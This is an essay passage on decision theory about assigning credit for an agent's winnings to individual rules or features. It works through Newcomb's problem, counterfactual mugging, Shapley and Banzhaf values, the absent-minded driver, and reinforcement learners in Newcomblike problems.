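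In another discussion, a forum user defended winning as a clear standard: the best theory is the one whose followers end up with the most utility. The user thought it was unclear what else changes when an agent changes her choice. It could be everything the choice causes, everything that logically depends on it, or everything correlated with it. The user proposed trying each answer on examples and keeping the one with the highest expected utility. But the expected utility depends on which answer we use to calculate it. In XOR Blackmail, paying loses $1,000 if we count only what it causes, and gains $999,000 if we count everything correlated with it. If we count logical dependence and evaluate the policy before the letter arrives, a policy of paying loses $500 on average.

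## Can responsibility for utility be assigned to axioms or rules?

Suppose we agree that the one-boxer's program earned the million. We might then ask which parts of the program deserve the credit. In 2013, Robert_Unwin suggested treating the program as a formal system, in which the decision to one-box follows from the rules much as a theorem follows from axioms. We could then try to isolate the rules that lead to one-boxing in this type of problem. He compared this to two people who reason from different sets of axioms, one of which is inconsistent. We might say that including a particular axiom makes that set inconsistent.

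He called this a "mere sketch" and gave no method for dividing the credit. The idea is still attractive, because if we could credit particular rules, we would learn which parts of a good program to keep. The policy-level criterion favors one-boxing but rates the whole policy or procedure, and causal credit, which does apply to a single decision, favors two-boxing. Logicians and computer scientists have built tools for similar jobs, and we can try them on decision theories.

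### Blaming an axiom for an inconsistency

The statements "it rained" (p), "if it rained, the street is wet" (p implies q) and "the street isn't wet" (not q) can't all be true, but any two of them can. If one person accepts all three and another accepts only p and "p implies q", we would naturally blame "not q" for the first person's inconsistency. If the second person instead accepts only p and "not q", we would blame "p implies q". So the axiom we blame depends on the system we use for comparison, just as the causal credit for one-boxing depends on the baseline.

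A removal test takes away each axiom in turn. Hunter and Konieczny (2010), in *On the Measure of Conflicts*, define it as follows:

Removal score of an axiom = inconsistency of the whole set − inconsistency of the set without it

The simplest measure of inconsistency is 1 for an inconsistent set and 0 for a consistent one. Each statement about the street then scores 1, because removing any one of them makes the set consistent. The scores add up to 3, although the set contains only one inconsistency.

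The test can also give an axiom too little blame. Hunter and Konieczny consider the set {a, a and b, not a}, in which "not a" contradicts both others. If we remove "a", the conflict between "not a" and "a and b" remains, so "a" scores zero. The same is true of "a and b". Hunter and Konieczny call this a significant shortcoming, since both statements take part in a conflict and should get some blame.

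Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this kind of case by asking how much else would have to change before a particular thing made a difference:

Degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before one voter's choice matters, so each has a degree of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it doesn't divide a fixed total, since the degrees add up to 6 in the close election and 11/6 in the other.

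Hunter and Konieczny use the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. We imagine the members arriving one at a time and credit each with the change in the total when she arrives. We then average her credit over every possible order. The three statements about the street can arrive in six orders. The inconsistency appears only when the last one arrives, and each statement is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the blame.

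For the set {a, a and b, not a}, the methods give these results:

| Axiom | Removal score | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| a and b | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| not a | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The Shapley value also gives a sensible result for lotteries. Suppose someone believes of each ticket that it will lose, but also believes that one of them will win. The removal test gives every belief a score of 1, whether there are three tickets or a million. With n tickets, the Shapley value gives each belief 1/(n + 1), so in a large lottery no single belief is much to blame.

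Shapley proved that his method is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Members who contribute equally to every group get equal shares.
- A member who never contributes anything gets nothing.
- If we add two games together, each member's share is the sum of her shares in the two games.

Hunter and Konieczny drop the last condition when measuring inconsistency, because they think adding two such measures is like adding degrees Fahrenheit to degrees Celsius. The condition makes more sense for utility, since we can add an agent's winnings from different problems. Livshits and Kimelfeld (2020) list uses of the Shapley value in economics, law and environmental science, and for measuring how much each input contributes to a machine-learning model's predictions.

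### Two features of a winning program

We can now apply these methods to a small example. The example and its arithmetic are mine, not Robert_Unwin's. We start with CDT and consider adding two features:

- **Feature A:** the agent treats her choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor also runs.
- **Feature B:** the agent chooses updatelessly, using the beliefs she held before her present information arrived.

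The predictor never errs. Without feature A, the agent considers only interventions on her act, so she holds the prediction fixed. This gives four programs, with the following average winnings:

| Program | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1,000 | 0 |
| CDT with A | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| CDT with B | 1,000 | 0 |
| CDT with A and B | 1,000,000 | 4,950 |

In Newcomb's problem, feature A is enough for one-boxing. The agent has no new information to set aside, so feature B makes no difference.

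An agent needs both features to pay in counterfactual mugging. With A alone, she knows that her answer matches Omega's prediction, but she also knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can only lose her $100. With B alone, she still gives weight to heads but doesn't think her choice affects what Omega predicted, so she sees a 50% chance of losing $100 and nothing to gain.

With two features, there are only two orders of arrival, so the Shapley value of A is:

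½ × (winnings with A − winnings with neither) + ½ × (winnings with both − winnings with B)

We can compare this with adding each feature to CDT and with removing each one from the full program:

| Method | A in Newcomb | B in Newcomb | A in the mugging | B in the mugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add it to CDT | 999,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove it from the full program | 999,000 | 0 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
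| Shapley value | 999,000 | 0 | 2,475 | 2,475 |

All three methods give A full credit for the gain in Newcomb's problem, so Robert_Unwin's idea works well there. But in the mugging, adding one feature at a time gives neither feature any credit for the gain, and removing one at a time gives each of them full credit. The Shapley value divides the credit evenly, which is a reasonable convention for two features that are useless alone, but it doesn't reveal anything more about which one produced the gain.

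These figures compare the average winnings of whole programs, so they don't settle the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. If we instead hold the contents of the opaque box fixed, adding feature A makes the agent leave $1,000 behind, and the feature's credit in Newcomb's problem is −1,000 instead of 999,000. We therefore have to choose between the locally causal and policy-level criteria before we can credit a rule.

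The proof that the program earns $1,000,000 relies on feature A and also on the premise that the predictor fills the box if and only if the program one-boxes. If she always left the box empty, even an agent with feature A would get only $1,000. If we let this premise share the credit, the Shapley value gives it half of the $999,000. Two-boxers might welcome this result, since they think one-boxers owe their money to the predictor.

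Researchers who study business rules have met a similar problem. *Towards Inconsistency Measurement in Business Rule Bases* (2019) objects to the ordinary Shapley value because it can blame elements that have to stay as they are. *Measuring Inconsistency over Sequences of Business Rule Cases* (2021) uses an adjusted version, which in its examples splits the blame evenly between two rules or assigns it all to a single rule. A designer who can't change the predictor could likewise leave her out and give feature A the full 999,000. This is sensible for someone who wants to know what to change in a program, but it makes the credit depend partly on what the designer can change.

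### Listing the features

We chose the example's two features for convenience, but we need a way to decide what the features are. One list comes from Garrabrant's grid, which Kollin used to argue that FDT and CDT disagree about what an agent is. Its three distinctions (causes or evidence, present or earlier beliefs, physical thing or algorithm) give eight combinations. If we start with CDT and treat the agent as an algorithm, we get Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which corresponds to CDT with feature A. If we also switch to earlier beliefs, we get FDT.

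MacDermott and colleagues get a similar list from mechanised causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. A mechanised graph gives each variable an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other inputs. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule. An arrow runs from this rule to the prediction's mechanism, because the predictor responds to how the agent decides.

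We can then describe a decision theory by what it does to the graph. A CDT agent intervenes on the decision and conditions on her observations. An EDT agent conditions on the decision instead of intervening. An updateless agent selects the decision rule and doesn't condition on her observations. An FDT agent does the same in a graph whose arrows can represent logical dependence as well as physical causes. MacDermott and colleagues combine three ways of calculating expected utility (evidential, causal and functional) with the two treatments of observations, which gives six theories.

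MacDermott and colleagues have fewer theories because they think an EDT agent needn't decide whether she is an algorithm. Evidence about what she will do is also evidence about what similar agents will do. Kollin disagrees about at least one case, the smoking lesion problem. He argues that an EDT agent who regards herself as an algorithm would smoke, because if she smokes on her theory's advice, her choice is no evidence of whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000, so adding the algorithmic view to EDT earns $1,000 in this case if Kollin is right and nothing if MacDermott and colleagues are right.

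The two lists also differ on updateless CDT. In my example, an agent with feature B alone intervenes only on her act, so she two-boxes. In a mechanised graph, an updateless CDT agent intervenes on her decision rule. The rule influences the prediction by ordinary causation, so she one-boxes. If we define B in this way, the shares change, although the full program and its winnings stay the same:

| Problem | Total gain over CDT | A and B, if B alone varies the act | A and B, if B alone varies the rule |
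|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 999,000 | 999,000 and 0 | 499,500 and 499,500 |
| Twins' dilemma | 999,000 | 999,000 and 0 | 999,000 and 0 |
| Newcomb with clear boxes | 999,000 | 499,500 and 499,500 | 0 and 999,000 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 4,950 | 2,475 and 2,475 | 0 and 4,950 |

These figures assume that both twins run the same program, and that the agent's physical rule can influence every prediction except her twin's choice. On the new definition, B gets all the credit for the mugging. The definitions also differ on which feature a designer should add to CDT for Newcomb's problem. On the old definition only A helps, while on the new one either feature is enough.

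The mechanised version of B has a practical advantage. MacDermott and colleagues point out that researchers could measure its effects by assigning decision rules to agents at random. They don't know of any experiment that would reveal the effects of a logical intervention, such as changing what a piece of source code outputs wherever it runs. However, we can compare the winnings of the four programs without intervening on logic, by running each one and seeing what it earns.

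### Cutting the same program differently

A feature can also gain credit when we divide it into parts. Levinstein and Soares describe an FDT agent as considering the outputs of her decision function rather than her physical acts. She also assumes that different systems running this function must give the same result. We could count these as two features instead of combining them in A. If the agent needs both of them and B to pay in counterfactual mugging, each of the three gets 1,650. The two parts of A then get 3,300 together, up from 2,475.

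The same thing happens with the statements about the street. If we combine "it rained" and "if it rained then the street is wet" into a single axiom, only two axioms share the blame. The share for "the street isn't wet" rises from a third to a half, although the two axioms are logically equivalent to the original three.

Hunter and Konieczny don't regard this as a defect. They give an example in which one set has contradictions spread over several formulas, while another has the same content in a single formula. Under one of their measures, the largest share of blame is 1/3 in the first set and 2/3 in the second. They want a measure to distinguish these sets because the formulas may represent separate pieces of information, perhaps from different sources. For example, if three witnesses contradict one another, it makes sense to divide the blame by witness.

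A decision procedure often has no natural division into axioms or rules. One program might derive "one-box" from rules A and B, while another with the same policy looks up the answer in a table. In the second program, the credit has to go to a table entry, since the program contains neither rule. So this kind of responsibility depends on how the program is written, and we can't discover it from the program's choices.

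Choosing the parts is also difficult when we assign responsibility for ordinary events. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. In a simple model that records only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, each child has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. In a more detailed model that also records whose rock hits the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause, and Suzy's degree rises to 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy throws and misses. If we rule that out because his aim is perfect, her degree is 1/2 again.

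Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, face a similar choice. They reduce the blame for an act if the alternative would have been very costly, as when a man could have saved someone only by giving up his own life. They acknowledge that which variables count as costs depends partly on the person building the model. But in these cases, facts about rocks and lives limit what a reasonable model can include. Fewer facts limit how we divide a program into rules.

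### Several ways to reach the same act

Suppose we add a third feature, E, which makes the agent count evidence as an EDT agent does. An updateless agent with E will pay in counterfactual mugging, because being someone who pays is evidence that Omega predicted it. So she pays if she has B together with either A or E. The credit has the same pattern as the blame in {a, a and b, not a}, with B in the place of "not a":

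| Method | A | E | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the full program | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Shapley value | 825 | 825 | 3,300 | 4,950 |
| Banzhaf value | 1,237.50 | 1,237.50 | 3,712.50 | 6,187.50 |

The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all groups of the other features, instead of over all orders of arrival as the Shapley value does. *Decomposing Inconsistencies* examines both values as ways to divide a set's inconsistency among its formulas. In our example, the Banzhaf values add up to more than the $4,950 gain, so they can rank the features but can't divide the gain between them.

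Feature A's Shapley value was 2,475 when only A and B were on the list. It falls to 825 when E, which does the same job, is added. A's removal score is then zero because E can replace it, but removing both A and E would lose the whole gain. It would therefore be a mistake to discard every rule with a removal score of zero.

We can think of A with B, and E with B, as two separate proofs that the agent should pay. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which studies how responsible each fact in a database is for the answer to a query, compares two ways of treating such cases. One gives a set of facts a value of 1 if it supports the answer. The other counts the minimal sets of facts that support the answer, so an answer with two separate proofs has a value of 2. If we count proofs for the mugging and scale the shares to total $4,950, B gets $2,475, and A and E get $1,237.50 each.

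Counting proofs seems wrong for utility, because Omega pays $10,000 no matter how many reasons the agent has for paying. But a second proof may be useful as a backup. Chockler and Halpern note that low degrees of responsibility can indicate that a system tolerates faults. If any one of three parts is enough to produce a result, each part has a degree of 1/3, and the system still works after two of them fail. A program with both A and E could similarly keep paying Omega if either feature failed.

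The choice of method can matter a great deal in practice. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) assigned responsibility to programs playing the card game Goofspiel. When they corrected what they regarded as two flaws in standard definitions of a cause, the largest total change in the programs' degrees of responsibility ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the attribution method. The researchers also proposed methods that stop an agent from lowering its own degree of responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change to alter the outcome.

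The number of possible programs also doubles with each feature that a designer can include or leave out, so ten features give 1,024 programs to compare in every problem. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, treat exact degrees of responsibility as intractable to compute and estimate them with a search method.

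### Credit across a mix of problems

A designer may not know which problems a program will face. Chockler and Halpern handle a similar uncertainty with the degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should expect before she acts. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The shooter who fires the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, but if each rifle is equally likely to contain it, each shooter has a degree of blame of 1/10.

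We can average credit in the same way. If half the problems are Newcomb's problem and half are counterfactual muggings, and B alone varies only the act, the average credit is about 500,738 for A and 1,238 for B. If we replace the muggings with Newcomb problems with transparent boxes, the figures become 749,250 for A and 249,750 for B. B now gets about 200 times as much credit, although we haven't changed the program.

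Shapley's condition about adding games justifies this averaging as long as the agent's choices in each problem don't depend on which other problems she might have faced. An updateless agent's choices sometimes do. In Newcomb's Revenge, Schwarz's reversed version of the problem, a demon rewards people who would two-box in the original. Suppose an agent knows that she is equally likely to face either version, and the predictors never err. The average winnings are:

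| Program | Choice in the original problem | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | 501,000 |
| CDT with A | One-box | 500,500 |
| CDT with B | Two-box | 501,000 |
| CDT with A and B | Two-box | 501,000 |

With A alone, the agent sees that she is in the original problem and takes one box, so she misses the demon's reward whenever she faces the other version. With B as well, she considers both versions and two-boxes. The Shapley value is therefore −250 for A and 250 for B. B gets positive credit because it prevents a loss that A would cause, even though adding B alone to CDT changes nothing.

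Unlike an axiom in an inconsistent set, a decision rule can get credit for repairing the damage done by another, and it may be worth including only because of the other rules in the program. Axioms can't get this credit because Hunter and Konieczny require that adding an axiom never make a set less inconsistent.

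## Does building a winning agent require such assignments?

The credit for a rule can change with how we divide up a program, even when the program's winnings stay the same. A designer who only wants the winnings might therefore be able to ignore credit, depending on whether she is trying to say which agent is best, find that agent, or explain why it does well.

To say which agent is best, she needs only totals. If V(π) is the expected utility of having policy π across the problems the agent will face, then:

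Best policy = the π with the highest V(π)

In counterfactual mugging, for example, CDT with both features A and B earned the most. The designer can install that program without dividing its winnings between the features. She must still decide how to calculate V, which causal and evidential theorists disagree about. But both can rank whole policies without dividing credit among a policy's parts.

The builder also doesn't need shares of credit to choose among a few finished agents. She can run each one on the same problems and keep the one with the highest average score. Choosing becomes difficult when there are too many candidates to run.

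### Searching through too many candidates

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky noted that a machine that can check proposed solutions can in principle solve any problem that has a solution by trying every possibility. But a full search would involve about 10⁴⁰ move choices in checkers and 10¹²⁰ in chess, so this method is impractical for both games.

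One shortcut is hill-climbing. The machine changes one setting slightly, measures the effect on its total score, does the same for every other setting, and then moves them all in the directions that helped. The number of measurements grows only in proportion to the number of settings. Each measurement gives a kind of local credit by comparing two totals, so nobody has to divide a total into shares. Minsky warned that on hard problems most small changes make no difference and a few make a large one, so the machine wanders on a plateau of equal scores.

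Minsky described a further difficulty, the credit-assignment problem. A chess program learns only at the end of a game whether it won, but a great many internal decisions contributed to the result. Minsky supposed that there were a million and asked whether each should get a millionth of the credit. He thought this could work only if the decisions were largely independent, and that machines with such independent decisions were weak at solving problems.

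Minsky's example of a failure was Friedberg's program, which tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long. Whenever one worked, the learner made its instructions more likely to appear in the same places in later attempts. It solved some very simple problems but took about 1,000 times longer than chance would have. Minsky argued that only functional groups of instructions, such as subroutines, can be credited for a working program. Features A and B cause the same problem in the mugging, where neither earns anything without the other.

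Arthur Samuel's checkers program did much better because it got feedback at every move. It estimated how good a position was, looked several moves ahead, and learned from the difference between its estimate and what it found.

Demski, in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, defines credit assignment as turning feedback into improvements to a strategy that has interacting parts. This differs from dividing up utility already earned. His example is a split among researchers who built programs out of many small rules. In the "Michigan" style, rules that produced good results received a reward and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated them. Parasitic rules then accumulated reward by activating useful rules without contributing anything. In the "Pittsburgh" style, whole sets of rules competed on overall performance, so no rule needed individual credit.

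Later methods assign credit locally without requiring each assignment to be correct. A policy-gradient learner, for example, credits a reward to every preceding action. Many of those actions don't deserve the credit, but with enough repetition the errors cancel out and the policy improves. Demski thinks this works only if the learner keeps returning to similar situations. The method also assumes that an action never affects an earlier reward.

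He adds that learning to act is harder than learning to predict. A weather forecaster later finds out what the right forecast was, but an agent sees only the result of the act it chose and has to estimate what the alternatives would have brought. A learner therefore needs some assumption about what would change if it acted differently, which is what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

### When local credit is enough

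A local criterion is adequate for winning in many problems, though Robert_Unwin thought it inadequate. The one-step deviation principle from game theory describes a large class of these problems.

A road has two exits. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 4. A driver who always knows where she is plans to leave at the first exit and, if she ever reaches the second, to leave there too. This plan is worth only 1. If she changes only her first decision, she gets 0, so that change looks like a mistake. But if we rate her second decision from the second exit, driving on is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. Once she corrects that decision, driving past the first exit is also worth 4.

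According to the principle, a plan for a finite problem is optimal if no change to a single decision would improve the result from that point on. We have to test every decision, including those at points the plan would never reach. The proof works backward from the last decision. If that decision is the best one available, we can test the one before it with the best continuation already in place, and so on back to the start.

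The principle requires perfect recall, meaning that the agent never forgets what she knew or did. It also requires that the world respond to her acts and not to her plan.

A related theorem helps programs play poker, where the players can't see each other's cards. Zinkevich and colleagues published it in 2007 as the basis for a method called counterfactual regret minimization. A player's total regret is how much more she would have won with the best fixed strategy, against the play her opponents actually produced. Her local regret in a situation, such as holding a pair of kings and facing a raise, is how much more the best single act there would have won her. The calculation weights each hand by the chance that the cards and the opponents' choices would have let her reach that situation if she had tried to. With perfect recall:

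Total regret ≤ sum of the local regrets, counting any negative ones as zero

If a game has 200 such situations and the average local regret in each is at most 0.01 chips a hand, no fixed strategy would have won her more than 2 extra chips a hand. She can therefore reduce her total regret by working on each situation separately.

If both players in a two-player game do this, and one player's gain is the other's loss, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In the earlier bluffing game, the bettor would end up bluffing on half of her worthless hands. Her bluffs have no local credit at that frequency, but the players still reach it because each keeps adjusting to the other. However, the bettor's regret holds her opponent's play fixed, so it doesn't measure how he would have responded to a different policy if he had known it in advance.

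### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting breaks the one-step deviation principle. In a 1997 paper, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed a driver who can't tell the two exits apart and, on reaching one, can't remember whether he has already passed another. In the standard version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can't plan to leave at the second exit, because he must treat both alike. He can only choose a probability p of driving on at any exit:

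V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest when p is 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

To check the policy locally, the driver at an exit needs a probability that it is the first. Over many trips with p at 2/3, he reaches the first exit every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so three-fifths of his visits are to the first. If he drives on there, he can expect ⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2 from the second exit. The local values are:

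Leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Drive on: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Neither act is better, so he has no causal reason to depart from the best policy. The local values are above 4/3 because the average over visits counts trips that reach both exits twice, and those trips are more profitable. The agreement depends on his assigning a probability of three-fifths to being at the first exit. If he thought the two exits equally likely, leaving would be worth 2 and driving on 1.5, and he would want to abandon the best policy.

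Passing the local test doesn't prove that a policy is the best one. Put this driver on the earlier road, where the exits are worth 1 and 0 and driving past both is worth 4. His expected value is now 1 − p + 4p², and three policies pass:

| Probability of driving on | Expected value of the policy | Local value of leaving | Local value of driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
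| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

If he always leaves, driving on just once would bring him to an exit where he would leave with nothing. Unlike the driver with a memory, he can't correct his second decision first. The policy in the middle row is the worst he could have, but it passes the test because both acts have the same local value there.

The general problem is hard for computers too. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) shows that choosing the best policy for a forgetful agent is equivalent to finding the highest point of a polynomial, of which 4p − 3p² is a very simple case. The polynomials for larger problems can have many peaks. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that even one-player games of this kind are NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that solves all of them. This remains true when the player always knows whether she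 has faced her present decision before. The paper also presents ways to turn some of these games into a kind that computers can solve efficiently.

### Recovering the best policy from causal credit

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that, as in the driver's case, CDT always endorses the policy that was best in advance if the agent weights each point where she might be by how often she expects to be there. Cooper and colleagues ask how far this result extends to problems with predictors and twins. They build on the idea that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be the predictor's simulation.

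Suppose the predictor is 75% accurate because he tosses a coin. On tails he simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes, and on heads he fills it at random. The agent might be the real one after heads, the real one after tails or the simulation after tails, and she gives each a probability of one third. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then:

⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

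On average there are 1.5 choices, one by the real agent and half a choice by a simulation. Multiplying the local advantage by 1.5 gives $499,000, which is also the difference between what the one-boxing policy is worth in advance ($750,000) and what the two-boxing policy is worth ($251,000). So in this case the local credits add up to the gain from the policy, if the agent counts the choices made inside the predictor's simulation as possibly hers.

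Cooper and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't need literal simulations. Any number of other things can depend on the agent's policy, provided that each one's behavior has a well-defined rate of change as her policy changes, and that each randomizes independently every time it acts. There are then beliefs about where she might be under which CDT endorses a policy exactly when no small shift toward any act would raise the policy's value, as judged in advance. The best policy always passes this test.

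CDT can also endorse policies other than the best one. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have been caught robbing a bank. Dorothea decides once whether to cooperate. Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The best policy is to cooperate about 88% of the time, which is worth about 2.19 to her. CDT endorses this policy, but it also endorses never cooperating, which is worth 2.08, and cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68, the lowest value of any policy.

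Without the smoothness condition, no beliefs of this sort work in every case. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent's policy is to one-box with a probability of at least one half. Her best policy is to toss a fair coin, which secures the million and adds the $1,000 half the time. CDT permits the coin toss only if both acts have equal expected value for her. Some belief about being inside the prediction might make the values equal. But if the clear box held $2,000 instead, the same belief would no longer make them equal, although the coin toss would still be the best policy. Cooper and colleagues don't allow her beliefs about who she is to vary with the prizes.

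A designer could use these results to justify a good policy to a causal theorist, but not to find one. CDT endorses the best policy only once the agent expects to follow it, and the agent may instead start out expecting to follow a policy that is merely stable.

### What learners do in Newcomb's problem

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study agents that have to find a policy by trial and error. In their first example, a company could test careful driving by having a self-driving car choose at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers can't tell which style the car has chosen, so they treat it the same every day, and careful driving probably comes out ahead. Once the company has sold many careful cars, drivers learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off. The experiment correctly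 measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but it missed how other drivers would respond to a policy of careful driving.

Their learners keep a running estimate of the reward for each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 0 or 10. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing. The average rewards are:

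One-boxing: 10p

Two-boxing: 5 + 10p

The whole policy: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But a learner that nearly always one-boxes will occasionally try two-boxing and get about 15, so it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, which lowers the learner's estimates of what each choice earns but keeps two-boxing 5 ahead. If the learner's behavior stops changing, it two-boxes every time and earns 5.

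Bell and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the learner's estimates become accurate and it almost always picks the act that looks best, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose acts all have the highest value given that the agent follows that policy. The absent-minded driver applied much the same test to himself. The policy the learner settles on can still be poor. For example, in a game where two players follow the same policy and each gets 2 if both choose a and 1 if both choose b, always choosing b is ratifiable.

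Raising p by 0.1 lowers the policy's value by 0.5 because the agent takes the clear box less often, and raises it by 1 because the predictor fills the opaque box more often. The learner compares acts at a fixed p, so its estimates include only the loss. Averaging over more rounds wouldn't help. By the same arithmetic, a simple policy-gradient learner should also drift toward two-boxing, though Bell and colleagues left such learners for later work.

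Their result depends on a predictor who responds to the probabilities in the agent's policy. They point out that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. The reward then depends on the act. With an accurate predictor and the usual prizes, one-boxing earns more on average, so the same kind of learner would one-box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reported that standard learners facing Newcomb's problem chose the act that maximized expected utility, possibly for this reason.

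Sometimes the best policy is also ratifiable. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, an agent goes to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as she does. Avoiding him is worth 10, and meeting him is worth 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. If she goes to Aleppo with probability q, her average reward is 20q − 15q², five times the absent-minded driver's formula. The best q is again 2/3, which makes both cities equally good. In simulations, learners whose randomness decreased slowly enough reliably found this policy. Learners that put nearly all their probability on whichever act looks best can't settle on it, because it requires mixing the two acts.

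A learner may be unable to reach even a single ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three acts a third of the time, but a learner near that policy tends to move away from it and never settles.

A designer can avoid these failures by having the learner rate whole policies. In the version with boxes worth 5 and 10, a learner earns 7.5 a round while it one-boxes half the time and 8 a round while it one-boxes 60% of the time. It would discover that one-boxing more often earns more, without working out what any single choice contributed. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners of this kind settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Bell and colleagues also say it is not yet clear how practical it is to predict a policy's value directly.

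In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that rates whole policies. Where it has no basis for assigning probabilities, it rates a policy by its worst case. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor of accuracy α that reads the agent's policy. Increasing the probability of one-boxing raises the expected prize if 10 × (2α − 1) is more than 1, so one-boxing is the better policy when α is above 0.55. The agent one-boxed above that point and two-boxed below it. But the researchers gave it the prizes and the predictor's accuracy, so it calculated the answer without having to learn anything. The test also involved no unknown probabilities, which suggests that the agent one-boxed because it rated policies, not because it considered the worst case.

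Some ways of training an agent require the designer to choose a rule for credit. The overseer in Oesterheld's example, who scores acts by their expected value, has to choose one. Rewarding the agent according to the money it actually earns avoids that choice, but the agent must then learn from a much noisier signal.

### Explaining why the agent wins

A designer who has found a winning agent may still want to know why it wins, especially if its circumstances could change. Suppose she selects a one-boxer because it earned the most against predictors who read its program. It then meets a predictor who uses only age, sex and education. If it keeps one-boxing, it forgoes $1,000 each time. The designer can't foresee this from its past winnings alone, but she can if she knows that the money came from the predictors' response to the program.

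She can learn this by changing one thing at a time and comparing totals, as in Greene's experiments on acts and theories. In Demski's similar example, a company's managers check whether sales dropped or costs rose when profits fall, and they may change nothing if the whole economy is doing badly.

An explanation of this kind describes what would happen if something were different, so it doesn't need shares that add up to the total. For counterfactual mugging, knowing that the agent needs both features A and B is more useful than knowing that each has a Shapley value of $2,475. A designer who knew only the shares might remove one feature and expect to keep half the money, but she would lose all of it.
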